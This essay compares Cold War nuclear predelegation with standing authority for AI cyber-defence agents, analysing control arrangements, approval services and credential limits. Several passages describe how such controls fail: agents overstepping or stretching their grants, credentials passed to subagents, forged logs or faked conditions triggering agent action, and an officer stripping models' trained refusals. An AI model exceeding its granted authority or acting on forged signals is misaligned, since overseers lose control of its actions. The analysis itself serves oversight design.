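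The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote to each commander separately. Their letter to the head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers, is now partly public as the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. The Chiefs wrote that the president had authorized certain commanders to use nuclear weapons in defence of the United States, its territories and its forces "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a specific decision by him or by someone empowered to act for him. They explained that an attack might disrupt communications. Each commander had to ensure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation", and had to treat it as lasting only until he could reach the president.

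Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, names the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command among the recipients of the instructions. Feaver and Geers put the total at up to seven, all of three- or four-star rank. Eisenhower worked on the drafts, tightening phrases he thought gave too much away. In June 1958 he objected that handing authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", though he conceded that a fast response might call for more delegation. He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. He also asked Thomas Gates, then deputy secretary of defense, to brief the commanders so that they all understood the instructions the same way.

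Lay looked for loopholes in the 1958 draft. The draft defined an attack as a major hostile assault that posed an immediate and vital threat, but one of its examples was a single submarine trying to enter a major American port submerged. It let a commander assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Soviet bloc, and Lay asked whether it might instead belong to a Middle Eastern country. A commander defending his forces could also strike every part of the attacking force, including parts inside Soviet bloc territory. Lay pointed out that, with long-range weapons, this could amount to retaliation.

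Grants of authority written for AI agents are prone to the same faults. "Isolate any machine taking part in an attack" arguably covers a fuel server that an intruder once used to relay a message, even though the wording sounds narrow.

President Johnson approved updated instructions in March 1964. That September his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, condensed them into a one-page memorandum, the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964). It covers four situations:

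| Situation | Must the commander try to reach the president first? | What he may attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defence against a nuclear attack on the United States through air or space | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air |
| Defence against an imminent missile attack from the sea | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets at sea or in the air |
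| Retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States | Yes, with every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Reply to a major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Yes, with every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Commanders had the most freedom where their weapons would hit only military forces. Bundy attributed this to Eisenhower's belief that such use was a much less serious matter. The last row of the table allowed more than it appears to. Burr notes that Eisenhower's instructions mostly did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces overseas, so the European commander could have answered a tank offensive in West Germany with nuclear weapons. A commander whose force was about to collapse could also stop trying to telephone for approval, although Congress had worried about the judgment of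 an officer in exactly that position.

### What later presidents kept

On 19 January 1961, the day before John F. Kennedy's inauguration, Eisenhower's aide Andrew Goodpaster showed him the book of advance authorizations. According to Burr's *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (2020), the book was part of the emergency satchel later called the Football. The same month Bundy, who was joining Kennedy's staff, warned him that under these authorizations a commander who faced a substantial Russian attack and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in force, and they remained so through the Berlin and Cuban crises. This chronology comes from the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

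By January 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had turned against the arrangement. He feared that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and he thought only the president should decide how to answer an apparent nuclear attack. In March 1964 he nevertheless recommended the update that Johnson approved, which was "basically the same" as Eisenhower's version.

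McNamara was describing mistaken action, but Bundy's commander has the facts right and stays within his authority, and the president would still have stopped him. Feaver and Geers think officers and politicians are likely to differ in this way. An officer may want to use his weapons before he loses them, while a civilian may accept the loss of a base to keep a war from growing. The logistics agent could likewise identify the intrusion correctly and isolate the fuel server, as its authority allows, when the commander would have let the encryption run for another hour so that the last convoys could load.

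The grants also went beyond defence. Feaver and Geers describe Project Furtherance, a plan that provided for "a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China" in certain circumstances if the president was dead or missing. The plan seems to have allowed a nuclear strike on China in response to something the Soviet Union had done. In October 1968 Johnson's advisers recommended letting commanders target either country alone, and responding to a conventional attack without nuclear weapons.

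Less is known about what happened after that. In 1976 the government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of the authority dating from the 1950s, but Blair's studies indicate that some of it lasted at least into the late 1980s. Knight-Boyle says the last formal grant ended in about 1992. Yet according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, unnamed sources told reporters in 1998 that some elements still existed, and the White House would not comment. Nobody outside the government knows whether any such grant exists today. Censors have withheld whole pages of the letter to Strategic Air Command, including most of its procedures. The National Security Archive also notes that early American war plans assumed massive nuclear use from the start, which fits badly with instructions meant to keep a local war from spreading.

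The circumstances described in the instructions never arose, so no commander ever had to use them, and the positive control they were supposed to provide remains untested. Supporters of delegation can fairly add that there is no public record of a commander abusing the authority in all those years, though abuse would have been hardest to resist in the crisis the instructions described.

### What advance authority buys

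Feaver and Geers argue mainly that predelegation defeats decapitation, because an enemy who kills the president or cuts his communications does not stop the response. Likewise, on the logistics network, an intruder who knocks out the chat service does not stop the agent from isolating the fuel server.

They also argue that predelegation keeps the chain of command legally intact, because a commander who fires under written instructions is carrying out the president's decision. Elected leaders keep the formal authority and can resume control when communications return, whereas under succession or devolution somebody else becomes the decision-maker, perhaps several people at once. Before the telegraph, governments similarly sent naval captains to sea with orders that covered what they should do while out of reach. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a signed grant that names the officer who issued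 it, so that an isolation the agent carries out while she is asleep is still her decision.

Whoever grants authority in advance can make the grant as restrictive or as permissive as they like. Eisenhower set different rules for firing at bombers and for striking the Soviet Union, and an operator can likewise set different rules for an AI agent for blocking and for wiping.

Finally, granting authority in advance costs almost nothing compared with hardening communications. Feaver and Geers attach the condition that political leaders must fully understand what they have granted. Otherwise, over the years, leaders and officers come to understand the policy differently.

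That condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because old grants stay in force alongside new ones. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* left in force an air defence authorization from 1956 and a policy on engaging hostile aircraft from 1952, so the Atlantic commander had to read the three documents together. *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers*, an article in the University of Pennsylvania's law review, reports that Congress and even presidents have not known the full range of delegations in force. Computer networks have a similar problem, and forgotten accounts with working passwords are among the first things an intruder looks for. Writing a grant for an AI agent takes little effort, but someone has to keep an accurate list of every grant and withdraw those nobody needs.

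Revealing some of the policy for granting authority in advance helps deterrence, but revealing too much shows an enemy how to defeat it. Feaver and Geers cite Britain's solution, a handwritten letter from the prime minister to each missile submarine commander. Everybody knows the letters exist, but nobody is supposed to read one unless there is a nuclear war. An operator could likewise announce that its agent keeps working when cut off, while keeping secret the signs that make it isolate a machine. An attacker who knew those signs could fake them to make the agent shut down the fuel server.

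### Speed, surprise and specialization

Feaver and Geers find three features of nuclear war that pushed leaders towards predelegation, and they find all of them again in network defence.

The first argument is speed. A cyberattack may take months to prepare, but once launched, it often does its damage before a commander can collect evidence, let alone prepare a response. A nuclear commander with advance authority would probably still have had time to think, but network defenders may not. Feaver and Geers therefore suggested that defenders may need an "automated authority to respond" rather than a delegated one. They expected this to be easy to grant for defensive acts. They thought a counterattack would need so much human planning that automation would play little part, which looks less certain since the 2025 intrusion in which an AI model did most of the attacking.

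Eisenhower's instructions delegated the decision from the president to an experienced general. Giving an AI agent standing authority automates the decision, which removes the general as well. Eisenhower's grant was acceptable largely because he had confidence in particular officers, and the need for speed doesn't justify the same confidence in an agent.

Speed also matters less if the defenders notice the intruder early. The program on the fuel server encrypts files within minutes, but whoever planted it may have been in the network for weeks. Feaver and Geers point out that attacks are slow to prepare and fast to carry out. Advance authority is most needed when the defenders have missed the preparation.

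The second feature is surprise. Feaver and Geers write that antivirus companies routinely gathered more than 100,000 unique samples of malicious code a day, citing a 2011 interview with the chief research officer of the security company F-Secure. Many attacks still went unnoticed. Nobody can predict exactly what the next attack will look like, so defenders prepare for broad categories of attack. Feaver and Geers conclude that advance authority in this field may have to be more permissive and flexible than it is for nuclear weapons.

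This is the weakest part of their case. Nuclear predelegation was tolerable partly because the president could describe the circumstances closely in a few pages. If surprise makes that impossible, the operator has to grant authority by goal, for example to keep the fuel system running, and the agent then decides what counts as an emergency. Surprise therefore makes advance authority both more necessary and more dangerous. Which effect is larger depends on how much of an agent's work its operator can describe in advance. Some of that work is fairly easy to describe, such as isolating a machine that is rapidly encrypting its files.

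The third feature is specialization, since political leaders rarely understand hacking well enough to direct it minute by minute. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, noted that a president can order an air strike at any time and it is over quickly, while a sophisticated cyber attack takes months or years of technical subversion. Feaver and Geers think leaders do better to settle the outcomes they want in calm conditions, and so "get what they want and not merely what they ask for". Similarly, a duty officer is better placed to judge whether fuel orders matter more than the evidence on the server on an ordinary afternoon than when an alert has just woken her.

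Feaver and Geers weigh these reasons against the difficulty of knowing who is attacking. They write that ballistic missiles have "a return address", but most hacking investigations end at an abandoned, hijacked computer. In 2008 malicious code got into US Central Command's systems through a flash drive, and investigators never established for certain who was behind it. The Pentagon could still respond by banning flash drives worldwide. Not knowing the attacker is therefore more a reason to limit advance authority to defensive acts, as Feaver and Geers do, than to refuse it. They also expect advance authority to go further down the chain of command than it did for nuclear weapons, which means trusting more people.

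An article in Small Wars Journal makes a much more extreme version of the speed argument. It predicts that in a war between two militaries equipped with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual work people can), the side that slows down to let humans intervene will have its forces shattered. This forecast about a hypothetical war assumes that a pause always does more harm than a wrong action. The fuel server is a counterexample, since isolating it by mistake leaves the convoys without orders.

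### Agents as subordinates

Major Cody Nichols, a cyber officer in the US Air Force, takes the delegative position further than Feaver and Geers and applies it directly to AI agents. In August 2026 he argued in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols 2026) that the Pentagon should stop treating agents as tools and organize them in units under human commanders. His model is mission command, the American doctrine in which a commander plans centrally, explains the goal, and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it, so that they can carry on without the commander.

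Nichols wants commanders to do three things:

- Learn what each agent can do. General measures of ability mislead, he argues, because the abilities are jagged. In test results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a thirty-hour robotics task in all six attempts, yet failed twice on a ten-second task that a three-year-older model had solved. He would certify agents task by task, as the services certify people.
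- Give the agent an intent that stays within those qualifications.
- Build trust by watching how the agent performs when it has lost contact with its commander.

Under this scheme, the logistics agent might qualify to isolate machines but not to restore servers, and its grant of authority would match its certificate. This is better than granting authority to "the agent" as a whole. It also gives the operator a reason to widen or withdraw the grant later.

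Nichols points out that many agents run on a vendor's servers and that an enemy can cut or corrupt that connection too, which other supporters of advance authority tend to miss. If the attack on the logistics network also breaks the link to the data centre where the agent's model runs, the agent can't isolate the fuel server even though it has permission to. He therefore wants units to run models they control on their own machines.

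His evidence is thin, as he partly admits. He has commanded dozens of agents since 2023, but as a hobby, on home computers, where they buy underpriced AI hardware before resellers can get it. When they fail he loses his own money, nobody audits him, and he says he won't pretend that what works in a basement will work in a fight. His experience is enough to show that an experienced officer can express an intent that current agents act on usefully, but not how they behave when a skilled adversary feeds them false orders.

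Watching agents work while cut off is a sensible test, but it takes a great many trials to establish much. If an agent completes a hundred independent exercises without exceeding its authority, its true failure rate could still be almost 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That may be low enough for isolating machines, but it is far too high for disabling servers abroad. The figure also assumes that a real attack resembles the exercises, and an attacker will try to make it different.

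The analogy between AI agents and human subordinates is weak on shared understanding. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, published by the US Army War College, quotes the army's doctrine as requiring competent subordinates in an environment of "mutual trust and shared understanding". Nichols's certificates cover competence. Eisenhower sent Gates to brief the commanders because he wanted shared understanding, and an officer who had served for thirty years under the same institutions already had most of it. An agent has whatever understanding its training gave it, plus a page of instructions.

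Nichols draws the opposite lesson from the agents' capacity to disobey. An American memorandum of June 2026 called for autonomous systems that "respect the chain of command". He argues that only something able to break a rule can respect one, so agents are subordinates and no longer tools. Even if he is right, this is an awkward reason to delegate to them, because negative control has to guard against subordinates that can break rules. He also removes the refusals that vendors train into models, because these refusals interfere with his missions, and retests the models before using them. He therefore relies heavily on external limits such as kill switches and restrictions on tools.

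Nichols concedes that the human commander remains answerable. When a person misuses delegated authority, the service can retrain, relieve or punish him. An agent has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind, so the officer who fielded it bears all the responsibility. Nichols thinks this makes command more necessary, because command stops people from hiding behind what their agents did. But the inability to punish an agent also removes one of the restraints Eisenhower could rely on. A general who fired without cause would have faced a court martial, and no comparable threat restrains an agent. Nichols would begin with intelligence and cyber operations, assign ten people to each agentic unit, and stop short of physical force.

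### An order that looks genuine

The most serious objection to granting authority in advance comes from Feaver and Geers's own chapter. A commander who can act without a code from above can also give an unauthorized order, and nobody below him can tell that it is unauthorized.

When a commander who was granted authority in advance orders a launch, the missile crew can use the authentication codes to confirm that the order came from him. But the crew cannot check whether the conditions of his grant hold, namely that Washington has stopped answering and that he made every effort to call. Those facts are known at his headquarters.

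The fuel server is in the same position when it receives a command to isolate itself. A command with a valid credential looks the same whether the agent detected a real intrusion and tried to reach its supervisors, the agent skipped the call because it was confident, the agent believed a forged message in a log file, or an intruder took over the agent's machine and sent the command himself. Under the assertive arrangement, the separate approval service would stop the last three, but an operator who delegates has deliberately removed that service so that the agent can act without it.

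Granting authority in advance is more worrying with an agent than with a general in one respect. A general's order to launch had to pass through people, a few of whom might have noticed that nothing on the radio suggested a war and hesitated despite their training. A server carries out an agent's commands without judging whether they make sense. However, an operator can give an agent a credential that only lets it isolate machines, whereas a launch order was nearly all or nothing.

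### How a grant stretches

In 1957 General LeMay told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing their planes for an attack, he would hit them "before they take off the ground". Feaver and Geers take this to mean that LeMay believed he had, in practice, acquired the authority to launch. But Eisenhower insisted that a commander must know for a fact that a nuclear attack on the continental United States had occurred. LeMay planned to act on a warning, so he would have started the war that the instructions were written to respond to.

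The wider authorization of 1957 took effect only when Eisenhower approved the detailed instructions more than two years later, so LeMay had no such grant to misread. He inferred his authority from having the bombers and a firm view of his duty. An AI agent with an administrator's password and the goal of protecting the network could likewise conclude that it had authority to act, even without a written grant to stretch.

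Authority granted in advance can be passed further down the chain of command. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked as a researcher for Admiral Harry Felt, the commander of American forces in the Pacific. In an interview that circulated as *U.S. Military Planned First Strike on Every City in Russia and China* (2017), Ellsberg recalled that Felt had delegated his authority to the Seventh Fleet, whose commanders had delegated it in turn. In *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, a newspaper report from Jimmy Carter's presidency, he described a major at Kunsan, South Korea, in 1960 who had twelve planes, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and felt that he could order them into action.

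The account rests on Ellsberg's word, though he gave it consistently over four decades and the documents make the first step plausible. The 1957 authorization allowed Eisenhower's grant to reach the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, "but not below that", as Lay quoted it. The Seventh Fleet's commander was at that limit, and a major was far below it. In December 1958 Eisenhower did not want commanders to pass the authority down, for instance to the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval.

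Felt's motive was understandable. His subordinates might lose contact with him just as he might lose contact with Washington, so the argument for delegating to him also applied to them, and to every level below them. Ellsberg adds that communications in the Pacific failed during part of every day, so a condition the president had intended for a wartime emergency was met on ordinary days. Similarly, if an operator lets an agent act alone whenever the chat service is down, and the service goes down for maintenance every Sunday, the agent has standing authority to act alone during that time.

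When AI agents start other agents, they do what Felt did. Suppose the logistics agent has to inspect forty machines quickly, so it starts forty helpers and gives each one a task and a credential. The simplest credential to give is its own. Its original grant might have let it isolate one infected machine when no supervisor answers. The agent could easily leave the clause about supervisors out of forty short task descriptions. Each helper may then isolate one machine in good faith, and the depot loses its network. Nichols recognizes this problem and would have commanders count how many subagents their agents start and how many taskings they issue that no human wrote.

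Adding agents does not provide the check that adding officers might. Nichols notes that subordinates built on the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) can fail together. A second officer might have refused the major at Kunsan, but a copy of a deceived agent will probably agree with the original if given the same logs.

Grants of authority may also widen without anyone deciding to widen them. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS, the research institute at the US National Defense University, describes people growing less doubtful and more reliant as their tools improve, until the limits of human control blur. An operator who has approved fifty isolations in a row has good reason to stop reading the fifty-first request, and some reason to make the authority permanent. Making it permanent may be sound, but it should be a deliberate decision.

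### What the delegators can answer

People who favour advance authority have a better answer than Eisenhower had to the problem of unauthorized orders that look genuine, because software can limit what an agent is able to do to nearly what it is authorized to do. The agent's credential could let it isolate machines only in the depot's part of the network, no more than three an hour, and expire at noon. Commands within those limits would still look valid whether or not they were authorized, but bad ones could isolate at most three machines an hour. The same limit would solve much of the problem with helpers, provided that they share a single allowance and cannot pass the credential on. The limits also reduce positive control somewhat. If the encryption spreads to ten machines in an hour, the agent can isolate only three of them.

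A second answer relies on undoing the action afterwards. An unauthorized nuclear launch could not have been undone, but an isolated computer can be reconnected the same morning. The supervisors need a record of what the agent did and why, stored where neither the agent nor an intruder on its machine can rewrite it. Nichols recommends that units preserve model versions, orders, taskings and every human intervention. Undoing the action works well for acts (a) and (b) on the logistics network, but it does little for wiping a server and less for an attack on someone else's.

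LeMay's example can also support delegating authority in advance. Before 1959 there were no detailed written terms for most of what he had in mind, so he made up his own. Eisenhower's instructions set out when commanders could fire and gave the president terms to hold them to. Similarly, if an organization refuses to write a grant of authority for its AI agent, its engineers may give the agent an administrator's password to save time. Written limits work only if people follow them, though. If Ellsberg is right, Felt had such limits and the authority still reached a major with twelve bombs.

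The last reply is that the people, or agents, who hold the authority may be trustworthy. Burr writes that Eisenhower had great confidence that his commanders would not overstep, and as far as anyone can tell, they did not. If agents can earn comparable confidence, it matters much less that their orders always look genuine. That confidence depends on measurements of how they behave, and Eisenhower had known his generals for years before he gave them the authority.

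## The case for authority that changes with conditions

Under both arrangements described so far, the agent holds the same means in calm periods as during an attack. Eisenhower's instructions named conditions, but his commanders had the means to fire all the time. Supporters of conditional control want the handover of the means to depend on circumstances too. Some students of nuclear strategy argue that every nuclear state already works this way, so the choice between assertive and delegative command is a false one.

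### When, rather than whether

Narang argues that every nuclear state hands over the ability to fire, because a leader who wants a weapon fired must at some point let somebody else fire it. States differ in when they do so, and he ties the timing to the purpose each state has for its weapons.

In peacetime, Cold War America and Britain's submarine force ceded the ability to fire nuclear weapons. Pakistan wants nuclear weapons that can stop an invasion by a stronger Indian army, so it would probably cede the ability early in a crisis. South Africa's apartheid government planned to wait until the middle of a war. It kept its six bombs in pieces, and only political, military and scientific representatives acting together could assemble one. If it feared defeat, it meant to reveal the bombs to Western governments, or test one, so that the United States would come to its aid. China waits longest,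 since its missile crews would apparently get the ability to fire only along with the order.

China's case shows that the claim is partly true by definition. A crew that receives the means and the order together has nothing left to decide, and few people would call that delegation. The timescale is still useful because it puts the two earlier arrangements on a single spectrum. An agent that gets a one-use password for each approved act resembles the Chinese crew, and an agent with permanent credentials resembles the British submarine crew. Narang thinks most regional nuclear powers fall between the two.

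The timing can also differ between weapons. Narang suggests that India might keep its land-based missiles under central control to the end but give a submarine's crew the ability to launch as soon as the boat sails.

### Three types of command

Arceneaux (2019), in *Beyond the Rubicon*, a doctoral dissertation on India, Pakistan and South Africa, built a classification on the same idea. Narang sat on his dissertation committee, so their agreement is not that of two strangers. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, lists the physical arrangements that go with each type:

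| Type | When subordinates gain the ability to fire | Weapons in peacetime | Locks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delegative | Peacetime | Assembled, in the hands of the crews | Few or none |
| Conditional | Early in a crisis | In parts, kept close together | Bypassable, if there are any |
| Assertive | Late in a crisis | In parts, kept far apart | Extensive |

The dissertation explains a state's choice by three variables: whether it faces an enemy with stronger conventional forces, how serious the domestic threats to its rulers are, and how much independence its armed forces have. Earlier theories identified similar pressures but could not predict which would prevail when they conflicted. Arceneaux tried to specify when each one matters, and tested his theory on archives and interviews with officials from all three countries. In the later essay he writes that assertive control typically comes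 from rulers' distrust of their own military, while a stronger enemy pushes a state to give its military the ability to use nuclear weapons early, before it loses them.

Pakistan illustrates the second pressure. Narang argues that it can keep tight control in peacetime because the risk of an unprovoked Indian attack is close to zero. If the Indian army mobilized along the border, Pakistan would probably fit warheads to its short-range Nasr missiles and prepare to move them towards the battlefield. The officers in charge of the missiles would still nominally need an order from the national command authority. If they could not reach it, each brigadier with a battery would have to judge whether the Indian advance threatened the state's existence. Narang says that Pakistan might then have ten red lines instead of one. Locks on the weapons might not prevent this. According to Arceneaux, Pakistan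 refused American permissive action links for fear that they hid a way to disable its weapons, and crews may be able to bypass the locks it developed instead.

India began nearer the Chinese end, planning to retaliate only after suffering a nuclear attack. Narang finds the recent signs ambiguous and thinks India may start to hand over the ability to use its nuclear weapons earlier, so that it could strike Pakistan's long-range weapons first. Some former Indian commanders have also suggested that India would try to block Pakistan's military communications, which gives Pakistan another reason to hand over that ability early. Each side's plans therefore affect when the other loosens control.

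### The Dead Hand

The Soviet Union automated the handover of launch authority with a system known as Perimeter or the Dead Hand, which Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe in *Out of the Loop*. Once somebody had switched it on, it monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for an active communications link to the leadership. If there was none, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

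Feaver and Geers note that advance authority can resemble automatic retaliation, and they give the Dead Hand as an example. In Schwartz and Horowitz's account, however, the Dead Hand automated only the transfer of authority, and a person still had to decide whether to launch.

The useful part of the design for an AI agent is that it required both conditions. On the logistics network, loss of contact alone would give the agent extra authority during every Sunday's maintenance, and signs of encryption alone would do so during the quarterly archive job. Requiring both would keep the agent from gaining authority in most of these routine cases.

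The operator could build this into the approval service from the assertive arrangement. The service would hold the password for isolating the fuel server and issue it to the agent only if a supervisor approved, or if the service's own monitors showed rapid encryption and no supervisor had answered for ten minutes. The agent would have no usable password the rest of the time. This works only if the agent can still reach the service when it cannot reach people, so their connection must not depend on the mail and chat servers. If that connection also fails, the agent cannot isolate the server.

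Schwartz and Horowitz were mainly interested in a more extreme system, in which a computer could launch without any further human decision. To test whether it would make a nuclear threat more convincing, they gave a scenario to British Members of Parliament and two representative samples of the British public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO countries, including Britain, against certain kinds of military help. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to read an ambiguous threat, an explicit nuclear threat that people would carry out, or an explicit nuclear threat backed by an automated launch system.

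Respondents found both explicit threats more credible than the ambiguous one and were more willing to give in to them. All three samples provided some evidence that the automated threat was more credible or more effective than the human one, but the paper describes this evidence as "somewhat inconsistent". Among the public, the automated threat also increased fear of Russia and support for military spending, compared with the ambiguous one. Members of the public thought accidental nuclear use was more likely under the automated threat than under the human one, while the MPs showed no such difference.

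These are answers about an imaginary crisis, and the paper stresses that it does not recommend such systems, but the reasoning is still relevant. Automation might add credibility because it leaves nobody to have second thoughts, so a leader who can easily cancel the handover gives up some of that credibility. A nuclear state therefore has a motive to make conditional authority hard to withdraw. The logistics officers have much less reason to do so, since an intruder seldom knows what the agent is allowed to do.

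### Conditions on the kind of act

An operator has to decide which of the agent's powers should depend on conditions. One way is to separate defence from counterattack, as Feaver and Geers do. Blocking or isolating hostile code does not require knowing who sent it, but a significant counterattack does.

Investigators often cannot find out who carried out a cyberattack. In the Moonlight Maze case, they spent several years on the theft of American technical research, encryption techniques and war-planning data, and learned very little about where the hackers came from. Trails run through countries that will not cooperate with the victim's police. Feaver and Geers consider redesigning the internet to tag every device with a permanent address, but they expect only slow progress, partly because the tags would also help governments suppress dissent. An AI agent that has to decide within seconds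 would find it even harder to identify an attacker.

The nuclear precedent also supports varying authority with conditions. Feaver and Geers think the case for advance authority was much stronger for air defence missiles than for offensive weapons. The missiles could be useful for only a short time, and they would have exploded mostly over the United States and Canada, so an unauthorized launch was less likely to widen the war.

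They leave open an exception for a counterstrike when irreparable harm is imminent, which would let a commander act against the attacking computer without knowing who controls it. They warn that disrupting a server connected with public health or safety could lead to war crimes charges, even if done in self-defence.

Feaver and Geers also expect the attacker's identity to be clear in a real cyber war, because there will be other evidence. That only partly weakens the attribution objection in the situation a military agent is built for, because an army that knows which country is attacking it still may not know whose server the attack is passing through.

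The line between defence and attack has other weaknesses. Feaver and Geers think advance authority in cyber operations is even more likely to spread beyond defence than the Cold War grants were, because the weapons are less destructive. Defence is also too broad a category for the logistics network, since wiping the fuel server is a defensive act on the army's own property but could destroy a day's orders.

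### Conditions on the stakes

Burak Oktenli's proposal to demand more authority for more important targets deals with the wipe better, because the authority required depends on what the act could damage. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) offers a more exact version. It defines a delegation envelope as the set of actions that an institution has authorized in advance. One of its example limits, "isolate a host but do not delete data", would separate act (b) from act (c) on the logistics network.

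Their rule for deciding whether an action falls inside the envelope works as follows. Take a proposed action and ask whether four things are true:

- the action does what the task actually calls for;
- it rests on evidence the agent is allowed to use;
- it follows a permitted method;
- the institution's rules on roles and approvals allow it.

The next step is to estimate the probability that all four are true together, given the agent's instructions and what has happened so far. The agent may act if that probability reaches a threshold, which rises or stays the same as the possible harm increases. The agent must ask in a borderline case, and it must escalate or do nothing outside the envelope.

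Suppose the operator sets the threshold at 90 per cent for isolating a machine and 99 per cent for wiping one. If the agent is 97 per cent sure of each of the four points, and the doubts are unrelated, it is only about 89 per cent sure that all four are true, so it would have to ask before isolating the server. An operator who considers one doubt at a time when setting thresholds will get an agent that asks more often than expected.

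Armesto and Kolb also require whole sequences of actions to satisfy further rules, such as limits on accumulated risk. An office might let an employee draft a payment instruction, and let her approve payments, but forbid her to do both for the same payment. Such rules would help with the agent that cuts off a fuel depot by blocking one suspicious address after another, which an outside check on single commands would miss. The operator could forbid any series of blocks that together stop more than half of a depot's traffic, but somebody would have to think of that limit first.

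They prove that if the operator makes the conditions stricter and changes nothing else, the envelope cannot grow. This guarantee no longer holds if the operator also gives the agent a new tool. An operator who connects the logistics agent to the backup system should therefore review the whole grant, even if she tightens the written rules on the same day.

The paper is a proposal and reports no new data. Armesto and Kolb are both executives at Taller Technologies, which develops systems of the kind they describe. A larger problem is that the formula requires a probability, and the paper gives no method for estimating it reliably. If the agent makes the estimate itself, an intruder who plants a convincing log entry can raise the agent's confidence enough to bring a forbidden act within its authority. Armesto and Kolb acknowledge that such estimates can be badly calibrated or gamed.

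### Conditions on the track record

A third method gives an agent more authority as it proves itself. Army Cyber Command, which operates, defends and attacks networks for the US Army, was using such a procedure in October 2026. Riley Ceder of Military Times described it from a conference talk by the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank. Soldiers watch agents do routine tasks, and a governance board decides whether an agent may do a given task unsupervised. Each agent has the same work role as a human, and the command trains it for that role as it would train a soldier. Teams of agents check in with the human team every day.

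Eubank said an agent took two days to finish work that had taken an analytics support officer six months. He also said all the work still had a human in the loop. The command had set up a way to release agents from supervision but, by his account, had not yet released any. Ceder does not report what standard the board applies.

Such a board might borrow the criteria that Armesto and Kolb suggest for a slightly different decision, when to make a routine part of a system's built-in behaviour. The routine should be frequent and have settled rules, and its rate of compliance with those rules should be measured with confidence intervals. Its permitted actions should not change when somebody rewords the instructions. People should be able to monitor it and reverse foreseeable failures.

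This method is limited because it depends on the agent acting often. An agent that blocks hundreds of addresses a day soon builds up a long record, but serious attacks on the fuel server are rare, so the record is shortest for the acts that would matter most in an emergency. The board also has to judge how the agent will perform alone, while the record comes from supervised work, in which a human may have corrected the agent before it went wrong.

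### The fuel server again

The three methods give different answers for the logistics agent. The last column of this table assumes that the agent may act while its supervisors are out of reach only if the act satisfies all three.

| Act | Kind of act | Stakes | Track record | If no supervisor answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Block traffic | Defensive | Low, if a limit covers the total | Long | Acts at once |
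| (b) Isolate a machine | Defensive | Moderate, since trucks may wait | Some real cases, more exercises | Acts after ten minutes if separate monitors also show encryption |
| (c) Wipe and restore a server | Defensive | High, since orders and evidence disappear | Very short | Waits, unless a tested backup is only minutes old |
| (d) Disable a server abroad | Counterattack | Highest | None | Does not act |

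The methods disagree most about (c), which easily passes the first test but does badly on the other two. An operator could instead let a long record make up for high stakes, but then an agent that kept succeeding at blocking would eventually be allowed to wipe, which takes a different skill.

On the night of the attack, the agent blocks the hostile addresses at three o'clock and asks to isolate the fuel server. Nobody answers. At ten past three the approval service, whose monitors have also detected the encryption, issues a single-use password for that server. The agent isolates it and leaves the wipe for the morning. The army loses ten minutes' worth of files, more than it would have lost with the delegative agent and far less than with the assertive one.

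### Forged and misread conditions

The password depends on two conditions, and the intruder can create both by taking down the chat service and running a harmless script that rewrites old files quickly. The approval service will then issue the password, the agent will isolate the server, and the convoys will leave without fuel orders. The intruder will have stopped the army's trucks without damaging anything himself. The same trick against the assertive agent leads only to an unanswered request, so conditional control gives an attacker some influence over when the agent may act.

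Ordinary events can also meet both conditions, so requiring two protects an operator only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Suppose each condition is falsely met on one night in a hundred. If the causes are unrelated, both are falsely met on the same night about once in ten thousand nights. But administrators schedule maintenance and archive jobs for the same quiet hours, so on this network the two could coincide four times a year.

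Schwartz and Horowitz collect nuclear examples of misread conditions. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early warning system reported an incoming American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, concluded that the computer was wrong and did not pass the report on. The Soviet Union also used a program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it data that mostly confirmed their suspicions, and its results contributed to the decision to raise the readiness of Soviet nuclear forces during a NATO exercise that year. When authority transfers automatically, nobody can overrule the computer at the moment of transfer as Petrov did, although the Dead Hand had a person in that position just afterward.

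An enemy may deliberately tamper with the conditions that set an agent's authority. In war games that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with military officers, officials and academics, many players who could exploit a weakness in the other side's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that had such an exploit went on to launch a nuclear attack. People may behave differently in games, but an operator should assume that an enemy who learns what the agent's conditions are will exploit them.

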